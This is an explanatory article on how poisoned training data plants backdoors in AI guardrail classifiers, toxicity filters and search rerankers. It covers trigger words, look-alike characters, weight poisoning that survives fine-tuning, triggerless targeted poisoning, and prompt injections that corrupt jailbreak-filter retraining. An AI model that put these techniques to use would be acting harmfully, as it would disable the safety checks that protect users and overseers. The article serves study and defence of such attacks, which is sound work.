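# Poisoned training data in safety classifiers and search rerankers

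## What guardrail classifiers, rerankers and backdoors are

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe before a larger system acts on it. A reranker is a model that scores documents against a search query and reorders them. In many AI products, that order determines which documents reach a language model. Both kinds of model learn from labelled examples. Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors an attacker wants. Guardrail classifiers and rerankers are usually small compared with the models they work alongside, but their errors can do more damage than their size suggests because the rest of the system usually accepts their output without checking it.

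### One prompt and one query

Suppose someone types into a chatbot, "Help me get into my ex's email account." In many products, this text goes to a guardrail classifier before it reaches the language model that writes the answers. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the full path as an input guard, then the main model, then an output guard that screens the reply. Some products have only one of the two guards. If the input guard returns "unsafe", the user gets a refusal and the main model never runs. If it returns "safe", the prompt goes to the main model, which may still refuse because of its own training, and an output guard may still block the reply. In a product with a single guard and a compliant main model, the user gets help with the break-in if that guard returns "safe".

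Larger deployments spread the decision unevenly over several models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system in which a probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's internal activations, screens every exchange using little compute. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger group of classifiers. Exchanges that the probe passes get no further screening, so one small classifier still makes the decision for most traffic.

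Suppose a customer asks a shop's help assistant, "Can I leave a fan heater on overnight?" The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives retrieved passages before it answers. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The system has already split its documents into short passages, or chunks. A retriever, the fast first stage of the search, picks the *k* most promising passages from the whole collection. The reranker, the slower second stage, scores each one against the query and keeps the best *m*, which the language model uses to write its answer. With *k* at 100 and *m* at 3, the reranker discards 97 candidates. If it ranks a seller's page recommending all-night use first and a fire service's warning twelfth, the language model never receives the warning.

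### From labelled text to a verdict

Developers build a guardrail classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early, well-documented example from Meta. The researchers took prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had collected and generated responses with one of Meta's own models. An in-house team then labeled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and by type of harm. The researchers used three quarters of these, about 10,500, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in roughly one pass over the data.

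Training sets have since become much larger, and people no longer write all the labels. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 1.19 million examples, some human-annotated and some synthetic, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). For unlabelled text, the team had several of its own language models vote on the label. Even without an attack, the mix of safe and unsafe examples can change how a model classifies text. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples relative to a balanced set, the trained model became more permissive and moved some borderline test items from unsafe to safe.

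What comes out of such a model is a number, and the label depends on a cut-off. Shieldstral, a guardrail classifier from the French company Mistral, shows the arithmetic plainly. Its input includes a yes-or-no question such as whether the text promotes violence. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next word, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that only the logits for "yes" and "no" count:

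$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With logits of 2.0 and 1.5, *p* is about 0.62, so a developer who sets the threshold at 0.5 blocks the text, and one who sets it at 0.7 lets it through. In other guardrails, the threshold is implicit in the output format. In *DARWIN*'s (2026) comparison, ShieldGemma's label depends on whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable next word, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, while for Llama Guard 3 the software looks for the word "safe" or "unsafe" in the generated text. *PGuard* (2026) describes tuning the thresholds on a validation set kept out of training.

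The choice of threshold affects how well a classifier performs. In tests for *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was better on average than any other model at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it did worse than another model on two prompt benchmarks once a threshold turned its scores into labels. An attacker therefore only needs to move a harmful prompt's score just past the threshold for the classifier to label it safe.

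Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, is among the newest guardrails that anyone can download. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, had about 155,000 downloads a month in mid-2026, according to its model page. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard and the older Llama Guard 3 among the widely used guardrails.

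### Why search needs two stages

A retriever of the kind in the heater example turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a query *q* and a passage *c*, Nie and colleagues write its score as

$$s_r(q,c) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_r(q),\, f_r(c)\big)$$

where $f_r$ is the embedding model and sim a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Since $f_r(c)$ does not depend on the query, the operator can compute it for every passage in advance. At search time the system embeds only the query and compares numbers, which is fast even for millions of passages. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a standard survey, calls these models bi-encoders.

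The speed has a price. The embedding model has to compress each passage before anyone has asked a question about it, and a page that warns against running a heater all night may end up with nearly the same embedding as a page that recommends it. A reranker usually has a different design, the cross-encoder. It takes the query and the passage joined into one input and returns one score:

$$s_{rr}(q,c) = f_{rr}(q,c)$$

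In a cross-encoder, any word of the passage can affect how the model processes any word of the query, so the score can reflect whether the passage answers the question or merely shares its subject. Nie and colleagues note that rerankers favour passages that are coherent on their own and contain an answer, and that a passage with high embedding similarity may still drop out during reranking. Nothing about a query-passage pair can be computed before the query arrives, so searching a million passages would mean running the cross-encoder a million times. It is therefore used second, on a smaller set of perhaps a hundred candidates.

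Poisoning can exploit the same design, because a cross-encoder's score can depend on any word in the passage, including one unrelated to the query. If the training data linked that word to relevance often enough, its presence could raise the score of a passage on any subject.

### What poisoned training teaches a model

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a style of writing or a topic. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace backdoors in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The experimenters digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, which caused the trained model to misclassify signs with those stickers.

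To plant a backdoor in a text model, an attacker inserts the trigger into some of the training examples and gives them the label the attacker wants the model to produce when it sees the trigger. For a guardrail, these examples might be harmful prompts that contain a rare word and are labelled "safe". The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added, so 500 in a set of 10,000 is 5%. In clean-label poisoning, every changed example still has a label that a human would accept, so a reviewer who checks labels against texts finds nothing wrong.

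Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, the study that tested both a guardrail classifier and a reranker, write the training objective as a sum of two losses. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\Theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(\tilde x,k)\in \tilde D} L\big(f(\tilde x;\Theta),\,k\big)$$

The loss *L* is large when the model's output is far from the label, and training adjusts the weights Θ to make the total loss small. The first sum is over the clean examples *D* with their correct labels *y*. The second sum is over the poisoned examples, where $\tilde x$ is a text containing the trigger and *k* is the attacker's label.

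This form averages each group separately, which gives a few poisoned examples as much weight as all the clean ones together. A developer who unknowingly trains on a mixed file normally minimises one average over the whole file, in which the clean term has weight 1 − *p* and the poisoned term has weight *p*, the poisoning rate. A poisoned term with a weight of 1% can still have much effect.

A toy model shows why it can. Let a guardrail's score for "safe" be

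$$s(x) = w\cdot x + v\,t$$

where *x* stands for the ordinary words of the text, *w* for the weights on them, and *t* is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 if not. In every clean example *t* is 0, so the clean loss does not depend on *v* at all and exerts no pull on it in either direction. Only the poisoned examples move *v*. At a rate of 1% they move it slowly, but nothing pushes back, and with enough training *v* grows until the trigger outweighs the harmful words around it. Meanwhile the clean examples, 99% of the file, keep *w* close to where it would have been anyway. A real language model shares its weights among all words, so the separation is only approximate. It is also weaker when the trigger is a common style or topic, because clean examples then contain the trigger too and do push back.

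Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that change only the labels of chosen training examples, such as every prompt on one subject. The subject then acts as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to insert anything at test time.

### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Two other kinds of attack are easily confused with poisoned training because they can produce the same visible failure, a harmful prompt that passes or a bad document that ranks first. One is corpus poisoning, which plants documents in the searched collection without touching any model's training. In the study by Nie and colleagues, the attacker can insert or modify a limited number of documents but cannot change the parameters of the retriever, the reranker or the language model.

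A run-time attack changes only the input to a model that is already trained. Examples are jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to slip past the safeguards, and prompt injections, which are texts that a language model treats as instructions. In the model card *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta warns that its guardrail may be vulnerable to such attacks. Fendley and colleagues review only attacks on training. They distinguish data poisoning, where the victim trains the model on tampered data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over finished weights.

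These attacks need different repairs. Deleting the planted document ends a corpus-poisoning attack, and a filter may stop a particular jailbreak, but a backdoor stays in the weights until someone retrains or alters the model. An attack may also combine the categories. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input. An attacker can easily give a guardrail the trigger by including it in the prompt. A reranker's trigger has to be in a passage, so the attacker needs a document in the collection as well as a way to tamper with the training data.

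### How to measure the damage

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output | 80 of 100 harmful prompts with the trigger get the label "safe": 80% |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger | 920 of 1,000 correct labels: 92% |
| False positive rate | Share of safe inputs that a guardrail blocks | 11 of 100 safe texts blocked: 11% |
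| False negative rate | Share of unsafe inputs that a guardrail passes | 31 of 100 unsafe texts passed: 31% |
| Hit@k | Share of queries for which a given passage appears among the first *k* results | Ranks 1, 2, 4 and 20 on four queries: Hit@1 is 25%, Hit@5 is 75% |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | Average of 1 divided by the passage's rank | The same four ranks: (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 4 = 0.45 |

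The variant MRR@10 counts any rank below tenth as zero, which gives 0.44 in the example. In search, what a metric measures depends on which passage it tracks. Hit@1 for the attacker's passage is an attack success rate, while MRR for the passage that actually answers the query is the counterpart of clean accuracy.

The false positive and false negative rates in the table come from Meta's in-house test of Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text. Even without poisoning, the model let through about 31 in 100 unsafe responses, so the effect of an attack should be measured as the increase over that rate. An attacker may also want a trigger that makes a guardrail block harmless text, in which case the relevant measure is the increase in false positives.

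Raising the threshold for labeling text "unsafe" lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Artificial Analysis suggests that a clinical tool should tolerate blocking more harmless text to miss less harmful text, and that a creative-writing tool should do the reverse. Rates from different systems are hard to compare. Anthropic reports refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its system mainly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Meta's test averages over thirteen kinds of harm.

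Clean accuracy is what a developer would normally check before release, and it is nearly blind to a backdoor. In the toy model above, *v* drops out of the score whenever the trigger is absent, so every value of *v* gives exactly the same clean accuracy. Real test sets may contain the trigger now and then by chance. If it occurs in a share *q* of the test inputs, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,A_1$$

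with $A_0$ the accuracy on inputs without the trigger and $A_1$ the accuracy on inputs with it. Suppose that a poisoned model gives the same labels as an honest one wherever the trigger is absent. Then, however badly it does on the rest, the two accuracies can differ by at most *q*. If a rare word occurs in 3 of 10,000 test prompts, the largest possible drop is 0.03 percentage points. The ordinary sampling error of a 92% accuracy measured on 10,000 prompts is about 0.27 points, nine times as much, and the developer seldom has an unpoisoned twin of the model to compare with in any case. A broader trigger is harder to hide. A topic that makes up 5% of ordinary prompts could cost up to 5 points of accuracy, and a developer would probably notice that.

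## Toxicity classifiers that pass harmful text carrying a trigger

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. These classifiers predate guardrail classifiers and do much the same job, labeling text "toxic" or "non-toxic". Researchers planted backdoors in them about five years before Tong and colleagues did so in a guardrail. The older experiments are better documented, so it is easier to see how such an attack works.

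### Poisoned weights that survive fine-tuning

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attack on a developer who downloads a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it on clean data that the attacker never touches. Before publishing the pretrained weights, the attacker plants a backdoor in them by training them on a file in which half the examples contain rare letter pairs as triggers and have the label "non-toxic".

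The attacker's difficulty is that the developer's fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. Let $L_P$ be the attacker's loss, which is small when texts with the trigger get the label "non-toxic", and $L_{FT}$ the developer's loss on clean data. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate *η* changes the attacker's loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$$

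If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, $L_P$ rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised negative products while they trained the poisoned weights. They also based the trigger words' initial representations on those of words typical of harmless text. Using rare triggers helps too, because a word that hardly ever occurs in the developer's data gets a gradient close to zero, so fine-tuning leaves its representation almost as the attacker set it.

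For the toxicity test, the victim model was BERT, a small language model from Google, fine-tuned on OffensEval, a public set of offensive and inoffensive posts. The attacker had either this same dataset or one of two substitutes, a set of comments or a set of tweets. The researchers put three trigger words into each toxic test post and counted how many posts the model labelled non-toxic. The posts averaged about 32 words, so roughly one word in eleven was a trigger. In the table, "plain poisoning" means training on the poisoned file without the penalty or the borrowed representations.

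| Data available to the attacker | Plain poisoning, gentle fine-tuning | Full method, gentle fine-tuning | Plain poisoning, harder fine-tuning | Full method, harder fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Substitute: comments | 74.2% | 96.7% | 57.1% | 81.7% |
| Substitute: tweets | 79.5% | 100% | 49.6% | 91.3% |

An unpoisoned model missed 7.3% of the same posts after gentle fine-tuning and 13.9% after harder fine-tuning, which used 2.5 times the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the success in the table. Performance on clean posts hardly changed. The macro F1 score, which combines missed posts and false alarms for each class and averages the two classes, was 80.2 without poisoning and between 79.3 and 80.9 with the full method under gentle fine-tuning.

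The attack's success still depends a good deal on the developer's settings. When the attacker used plain poisoning and had access to the developer's own data, the harder fine-tuning cut the success rate from 99.2% to 56.7%, so the 100% figures don't show that a backdoor in downloaded weights always survives.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) addressed this weakness. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes the network's top layers, so its attack also trains the backdoor into the lower layers, where fine-tuning does less to remove it. A single trigger word worked less well in long film reviews than in single sentences, because a long text gives the classifier more evidence that competes with the trigger. The results became similar only when the reviews contained a trigger about every ten words.

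### Look-alike letters and generated sentences

Nonsense letter pairs in the middle of a comment look odd to a human reader, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, tested whether less conspicuous triggers would work. They returned to poisoning the training data. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture and controls less than 3% of the training examples, for instance through web pages that a developer later collects.

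The data came from a public competition on toxic comments. Of its 159,571 comments, 16,225 were toxic, and the researchers matched these with an equal number of harmless ones. They kept a tenth of these 32,450 comments for validation and trained BERT on the rest. Each poisoned example was a comment with a trigger and the label "non-toxic". On this task they measured ordinary performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The clean model had an AUC of 94.80%.

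One kind of trigger replaces a few letters with nearly identical characters from other alphabets, so a human still reads the same word. BERT's tokenizer, the software that splits text into units for the model, does not recognise the altered word and replaces it with a placeholder for unknown text, which is a very distinctive symbol to the model. At a poisoning rate of 3%, a trigger of two or more replaced characters succeeded more than 92% of the time anywhere in the comment. At 0.3% (87 examples), a three-character trigger at the start still succeeded 97.91% of the time, with an AUC of 95.25%.

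Because a filter for misspelled words can catch such characters, Li and colleagues also tried whole sentences written by a language model as triggers. The model continued each comment differently, so no particular word was the signal. With an older, clumsier generator, 292 poisoned examples (1% of the training set) gave a success rate of 99.40%. With a more fluent one based on GPT-2, 876 examples (3%) gave 97%. AUC stayed within about a tenth of a point of the clean model's in both cases.

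Li and colleagues did not identify the exact feature that the classifier had learned to recognise, but they suspected some property of machine-written text, perhaps its repetitiveness or the predictability of its words. The trigger was not the subject matter, because with the more fluent generator the training sentences covered subjects such as law, religion and science, while the test sentences were about the military and monsters. It was not a lack of offensive words either, since some of the generated sentences contained insults and still turned the label to "non-toxic". Average sentence length hardly differed from that of the original comments.

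The success rates of 97% and 99% are upper limits on the backdoor's own effect, because the generated sentence replaced the second half of each poisoned comment. If the abuse was in that half, even an unpoisoned classifier might pass what remained. The look-alike letters leave the whole comment readable to a human, but they may hide an insult from the model if they fall in the offensive word.

The second trigger, a machine-written style, also depended on that style being rare. In 2021 a set of web comments contained little machine-written text, so the style was as unusual as a nonsense word. Current guardrails such as Qwen3Guard train partly on synthetic examples. A generator's style is probably a much weaker trigger if it is common among both safe and unsafe clean examples.

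### Why a rare word can outweigh an insult

It may seem strange that a few characters can cancel a whole sentence of abuse. The toy guardrail introduced earlier makes it less so. With the sign turned round, so that a positive score means "unsafe", it is

$$z = w\cdot x + v\,t, \qquad P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

with *v* again the trigger's weight. Take a toxic comment whose ordinary words add up to a score of +4. The model gives it a 98% probability of being unsafe. If the trigger has a learned weight of −6, the same comment with the trigger scores −2, which is a probability of 12%, and the guardrail passes it. The insult still counts for +4. The model simply adds a larger number with the opposite sign.

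The weight costs nothing on clean text, because the trigger never occurs there. How fast it builds up depends on the poisoned examples alone. Suppose that a share *p* of the training file consists of comments like this one, with the trigger and the label "safe", and that the other weights stay fixed. The usual training loss for such classifiers then pulls *v* downwards with a force of

$$p\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4+v)}}$$

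When *v* is 0, the fraction is 0.98, because the model assigns a probability close to 1 to an answer that the label contradicts. The fraction falls as the trigger comes to account for the label, reaching 0.5 at *v* = −4 and 0.12 at *v* = −6. With a learning rate of 1 and 1% poisoned examples, *v* takes about 500 steps to reach −4, where the comment is exactly on the decision boundary, and about 1,340 to reach −6. With 10% poisoned examples, it takes a tenth as many steps. In this model, the poisoning rate determines how fast the backdoor forms, and a low rate prevents it only if training stops before it has formed.

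Now let the trigger be a word that clean comments also contain. Suppose that $n_p$ poisoned comments with the word have the label "safe" and $n_c$ ordinary toxic comments with the word have the label "unsafe", all with a score of +4 from their other words. Counting only these comments, training settles where

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid \text{toxic words and trigger}) = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_p}$$

To get toxic comments containing the trigger past a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs more poisoned examples than there are correctly labeled toxic comments containing it. A hundred poisoned comments are easily enough if the trigger is a rare word that occurs by chance in only two or three toxic comments. They would not be enough for "the", which might occur in 3,000 toxic comments in the same file, because the predicted probability of toxicity would still be 97%.

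A trigger needs to be rare in the training data, but it can be common elsewhere. In another experiment, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers in a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier labelled every negative review containing one of these names as positive, and its accuracy on clean reviews was 92%. These names are common on the web but presumably almost absent from film reviews.

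The toy model also suggests that a backdoor should fail on strongly toxic comments. A comment whose words add up to +7 still scores +1 with the trigger, which is a 73% probability of toxicity, and stays blocked. Kurita and colleagues found something similar with spam. Even with the developer's own data and 30 trigger words per email, their full method got only 57.8% of spam past the filter when performance on clean email stayed near normal. They guessed that spam is too easy to recognize because it repeatedly mentions drugs and quick riches. The emails were also about ten times as long as the toxic posts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of strong evidence from the effect of length.

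Unlike the toy model, which adds up fixed word weights, a language model can let the trigger override the rest of the text. The toy model therefore does not predict the success rate in any particular network.

### A poisoned guardrail

Tong and colleagues applied the idea to a guardrail built from a language model. The test is a short case study near the end of their paper, which is mainly about judges, language models that grade other models' answers. They poisoned 10% of the training data of a model they call Llama-3.1-1B-Guard. Attack success rose from 45.03% to 82.87%, while clean accuracy went from 92.72% to 92.74%.

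The change in clean accuracy, one prompt in 5,000, is as small as the toy model would lead one to expect.

On its own, the 82.87% attack success rate overstates the effect of poisoning, because the unpoisoned guardrail already gave the attacker's answer 45.03% of the time. Poisoning added 37.84 percentage points. If both rates come from the same unsafe prompts, the clean model caught 54.97% of them and the poisoned model caught 17.13%. The poisoned model therefore missed at least about 69% of the prompts that the clean model caught, and more if it caught any that the clean model missed.

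A miss rate of 45% sits awkwardly beside a clean accuracy of almost 93%. If the guardrail missed 45.03% of unsafe prompts in the accuracy test as well, those misses alone cannot exceed its total error of 7.28%. Unsafe prompts can then have made up at most

$$\frac{7.28}{45.03} \approx 16\%$$

of that test. Such a test is possible, and ordinary traffic contains fewer unsafe prompts still. But a guardrail that passed everything would already be right at least 84% of the time on it, so the reassuring accuracy figure would say little about how well the model detects harm.

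The paper's definition of attack success allows another explanation. For the judges, Tong and colleagues measure the share of all runs that produce the attacker's preferred output, and they warn that this output may also appear for reasons unrelated to the attack. For a guardrail, the same measure would be the share of prompts it labels "safe". If the test mixed harmless and harmful prompts, much of the 45.03% would be correct answers.

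The guardrail's miss rate can be estimated from the published figures, assuming that one mixed set served for both measures and that the trigger had no effect on the clean model. An accuracy of 92.72% and a "safe" rate of 45.03% then imply that between 48% and 62% of the prompts were unsafe, and that the clean guardrail missed at most about 12% of those. After poisoning, the model labelled only 17.13% of all prompts "unsafe". Even if all of these were unsafe, it missed at least 64% of the unsafe prompts. The attack would then have raised the miss rate from at most about 12% to at least 64%, a larger rise than the 37.84 points reported in the paper.

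According to the case study, poisoning led the guardrail to label unsafe data as safe, which suggests that the test used only unsafe prompts. The accuracy figure is easier to explain if the test set also included safe prompts. Either way, the backdoor did serious damage, but the extent of that damage is very uncertain.

The paper also defines clean accuracy in two ways. The main text defines it as agreement with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and an appendix defines it as agreement with the unpoisoned model. The appendix definition cannot apply to the unpoisoned model's score of 92.72%, because that model would agree with itself 100% of the time. If the main definition applies, the score measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which may be wrong about some prompts.

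The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its main misclassification rate: 89% in the abstract, 82.9% in the introduction, 83.9% in the case study and 83% in the conclusion. The results table gives 82.87%, which rounds to the figures in the introduction and conclusion. The 83.9% may be a one-digit typo, and the 89% matches nothing in the table, so 82.87% is the figure to use.

A more serious problem is that the paper and its appendices do not name the guardrail's test set, state the trigger or report how much control the attacker had over the training data. The last omission matters because in the paper's main experiment, with a rare word as the trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from about 1% to 94% depending on that control. The case study also does not test a defence on the guardrail, although the paper recommends model merging for judges.

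Li and colleagues got more than 97% with a thirtieth of this poisoning rate. The guardrail may have been harder to change because it had already learned to detect harm from a large dataset, while BERT was learning the task from scratch on data that included the poison. Alternatively, the trigger may have been less distinctive, or the training may have been shorter. Too little is known about the set-up to conclude from this comparison that newer guardrails resist poisoning better than older toxicity classifiers.

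### Poisoning one comment without a trigger

All these attacks need the trigger both in the training data and in the text that is meant to pass. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. To get a specific misogynistic comment past a moderation system, the attacker adds examples to its training set that make the classifier misjudge that comment. The examples come from the existing training data, either unchanged or paraphrased.

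The method relies on what the researchers call opponents, training examples that push the prediction for a chosen test text in the wrong direction. The term belongs to TracIn, a technique for estimating how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Its central quantity is the inner product of gradients that also governs whether fine-tuning erases a backdoor. A training step on example *i* changes the loss on the target comment *c* by about

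$$\Delta \ell_c \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_i\cdot\nabla \ell_c$$

When the product is negative, training on example *i* makes the model worse on the target. TracIn adds up these products over several points in training.

In the toy classifier, an opponent of a misogynistic comment is easy to picture. It is a comment with the label "safe" that shares words with the target. One step of training on it lowers the target's score by

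$$\eta\; p_i\,(x_i\cdot x_c)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's current probability that the opponent is unsafe and $x_i\cdot x_c$ is the number of words that the two comments share. The effect is largest for harmless comments that the model finds suspicious, such as one that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Let the model rate such a comment 30% unsafe, let it share four words with the target and let the learning rate be 0.1. Each step then takes 0.12 off the target's score. A target at +1, which the model considers 73% likely to be unsafe, crosses the boundary after about nine steps if the 30% stays constant. In practice it falls as the model learns, and toxic comments with the same words push back.

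The attack described here doesn't require false labels, and if the added copies keep the labels of the originals, it is clean-label poisoning. An earlier attack on single film reviews was much easier to notice. One of its training texts, reproduced in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), was "a wonderful comesowdergo-age tale". That paper used influence estimates for the opposite purpose, to find which input an attacker had targeted.

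On two datasets, Enneifer and colleagues found that a small fraction of malicious examples could change the classification of a target comment, while performance on other comments stayed almost the same. The attack also transferred between models, which makes it more realistic, because an attacker who cannot inspect the moderation system could use a different classifier to choose the examples.

A backdoor lets through any number of harmful texts, including ones written after the model was trained, whereas triggerless poisoning works only for a comment that the attacker has chosen beforehand. The attacker has to repeat the whole effort for each new comment. Triggerless poisoning also requires the attacker to know the training data, or data similar enough to supply the opponents, and to get the additions into the file before the developer trains the model. Someone who just wants to post abuse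 has easier options. The attack makes more sense for a text that will circulate in identical copies, such as a slogan or a passage from a manifesto.

How often the attack works also depends on which comment the attacker picks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that evaluations of targeted poisoning report average success over randomly selected targets. An average of 60% could mean that every comment gets through in six attempts out of ten, or that borderline comments always get through and blatant ones never do. The toy classifier suggests something closer to the second, since the score of a target at +4 must move four times as far as that of one at +1, and the target at +4 usually has more toxic comments like it in the training data. The difference is considerable for a moderator, because an unpoisoned classifier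 might have passed a borderline comment anyway.

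## A jailbreak filter poisoned through the attacks it learns from

To poison a toxicity classifier, an attacker had to get edited examples into a training file they hadn't been invited to contribute to. But a developer who retrains a guardrail on newly discovered jailbreaks takes training text from outsiders who are trying to defeat it.

### Learning from each new jailbreak

No known guardrail stops every jailbreak, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for jailbreaks that succeed and quickly retrain the guardrail to block the whole family of similar attacks. One or two examples are too few for fine-tuning, so a separate language model (called the expanding model here) writes many variants of each, applying the same strategy to other harmful goals. The developer labels all the variants "unsafe", adds an equal number of ordinary user queries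 labelled "safe", and fine-tunes the guardrail on the mixture.

The researchers tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each behind Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail from Meta. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy. With only one observed example of each strategy, retraining cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new jailbreaks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the training examples had used other codes.

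More varied examples greatly lowered the success rate. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it averaged about 1.3% over both kinds of test, compared with 12% when the researchers used the same number of examples but made them all copies of the original jailbreaks. The quality of the model that generated the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall with every step up in quality.

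Retraining on so many attacks could make a guardrail flag harmless queries too, so Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training to make the system refuse as many queries as before. They also warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to evade it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a larger test, on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break the company's classifiers. Anthropic trained a new classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. The false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier now blocked more general biology. An update can therefore cause some over-blocking of a single subject even when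 nobody has poisoned the training data, so a developer could mistake the effect of poisoning for an ordinary side effect.

### Text that the attacker writes

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found an attack of the kind Peng and colleagues had warned about. The expanding model is meant to imitate a caught jailbreak, but because it is a language model, it may also follow any instructions the jailbreak contains. An attacker can therefore include a prompt injection that makes the model write something other than variants of the jailbreak. Whatever it writes goes into the training set as "unsafe", since everything from this step is supposed to be a jailbreak.

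This attacker cannot tamper with the safe examples or choose a label, and so has less control than those in the toxicity experiments. The submission must also pass for a real jailbreak, or the developer will discard it. Poisoned submissions easily met this condition. A language model that checked them judged 97% harmful, compared with 90% of the unaltered submissions.

The guardrail in the main experiments was Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters. Its training set consisted of 3,000 synthetic jailbreaks and 3,000 ordinary queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Versions of Google's Gemini wrote the synthetic jailbreaks from 900 originals, 300 for each of three strategies, so an original yielded 3.33 variants on average. The attacker poisoned 18 of the 300 originals for one strategy, which gives

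$$18\times\frac{1000}{300}=60 \text{ training examples}, \qquad \frac{60}{6000}=1\%$$

This is a tenth of the rate that Tong and colleagues used on their guardrail. The actual rate was even lower because the expanding model did not always follow the injected instructions.

The paper's impact statement describes one submission growing into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in these experiments it grew into three or four. Hundreds would be realistic in the original scheme, which generates 1,000 variants from a single observed jailbreak. With six strategies and about 12,000 training examples, one poisoned submission could supply a twelfth of the training data. Developers who react sooner to a new kind of jailbreak have fewer submissions to work from, so each one has more influence.

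Huang and colleagues did not attack a production system. They describe Rapid Response as deployed in Anthropic's safeguards, but the company's own wording is slightly weaker. Its safeguards report says that Anthropic "can use" the method, and its public announcement lists training on synthetic jailbreaks among the ways it can repair its classifiers. Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across a range of weapons questions, so it receives attack text from outsiders. The published report leaves out confidential details of the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how well the attack would work on them.

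### Why anyone would want harmless requests blocked

The more surprising of the two attacks in *Rapid Poison* makes the guardrail block harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might do this. The first is that a guardrail that blocks too much is unusable, and if the developer raises the threshold to make it usable again, it will miss more jailbreaks. The second is that the attacker may want to block questions about one subject or company. If a chatbot refuses every question that mentions a certain product, the product's maker suffers, and users who don't ask about it may never notice.

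*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already treated such false positives as a denial-of-service attack that attackers can cause with adversarial prompts or poisoned fine-tuning. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that someone who can't make a guarded system answer a harmful request may still be able to make it refuse ordinary ones.

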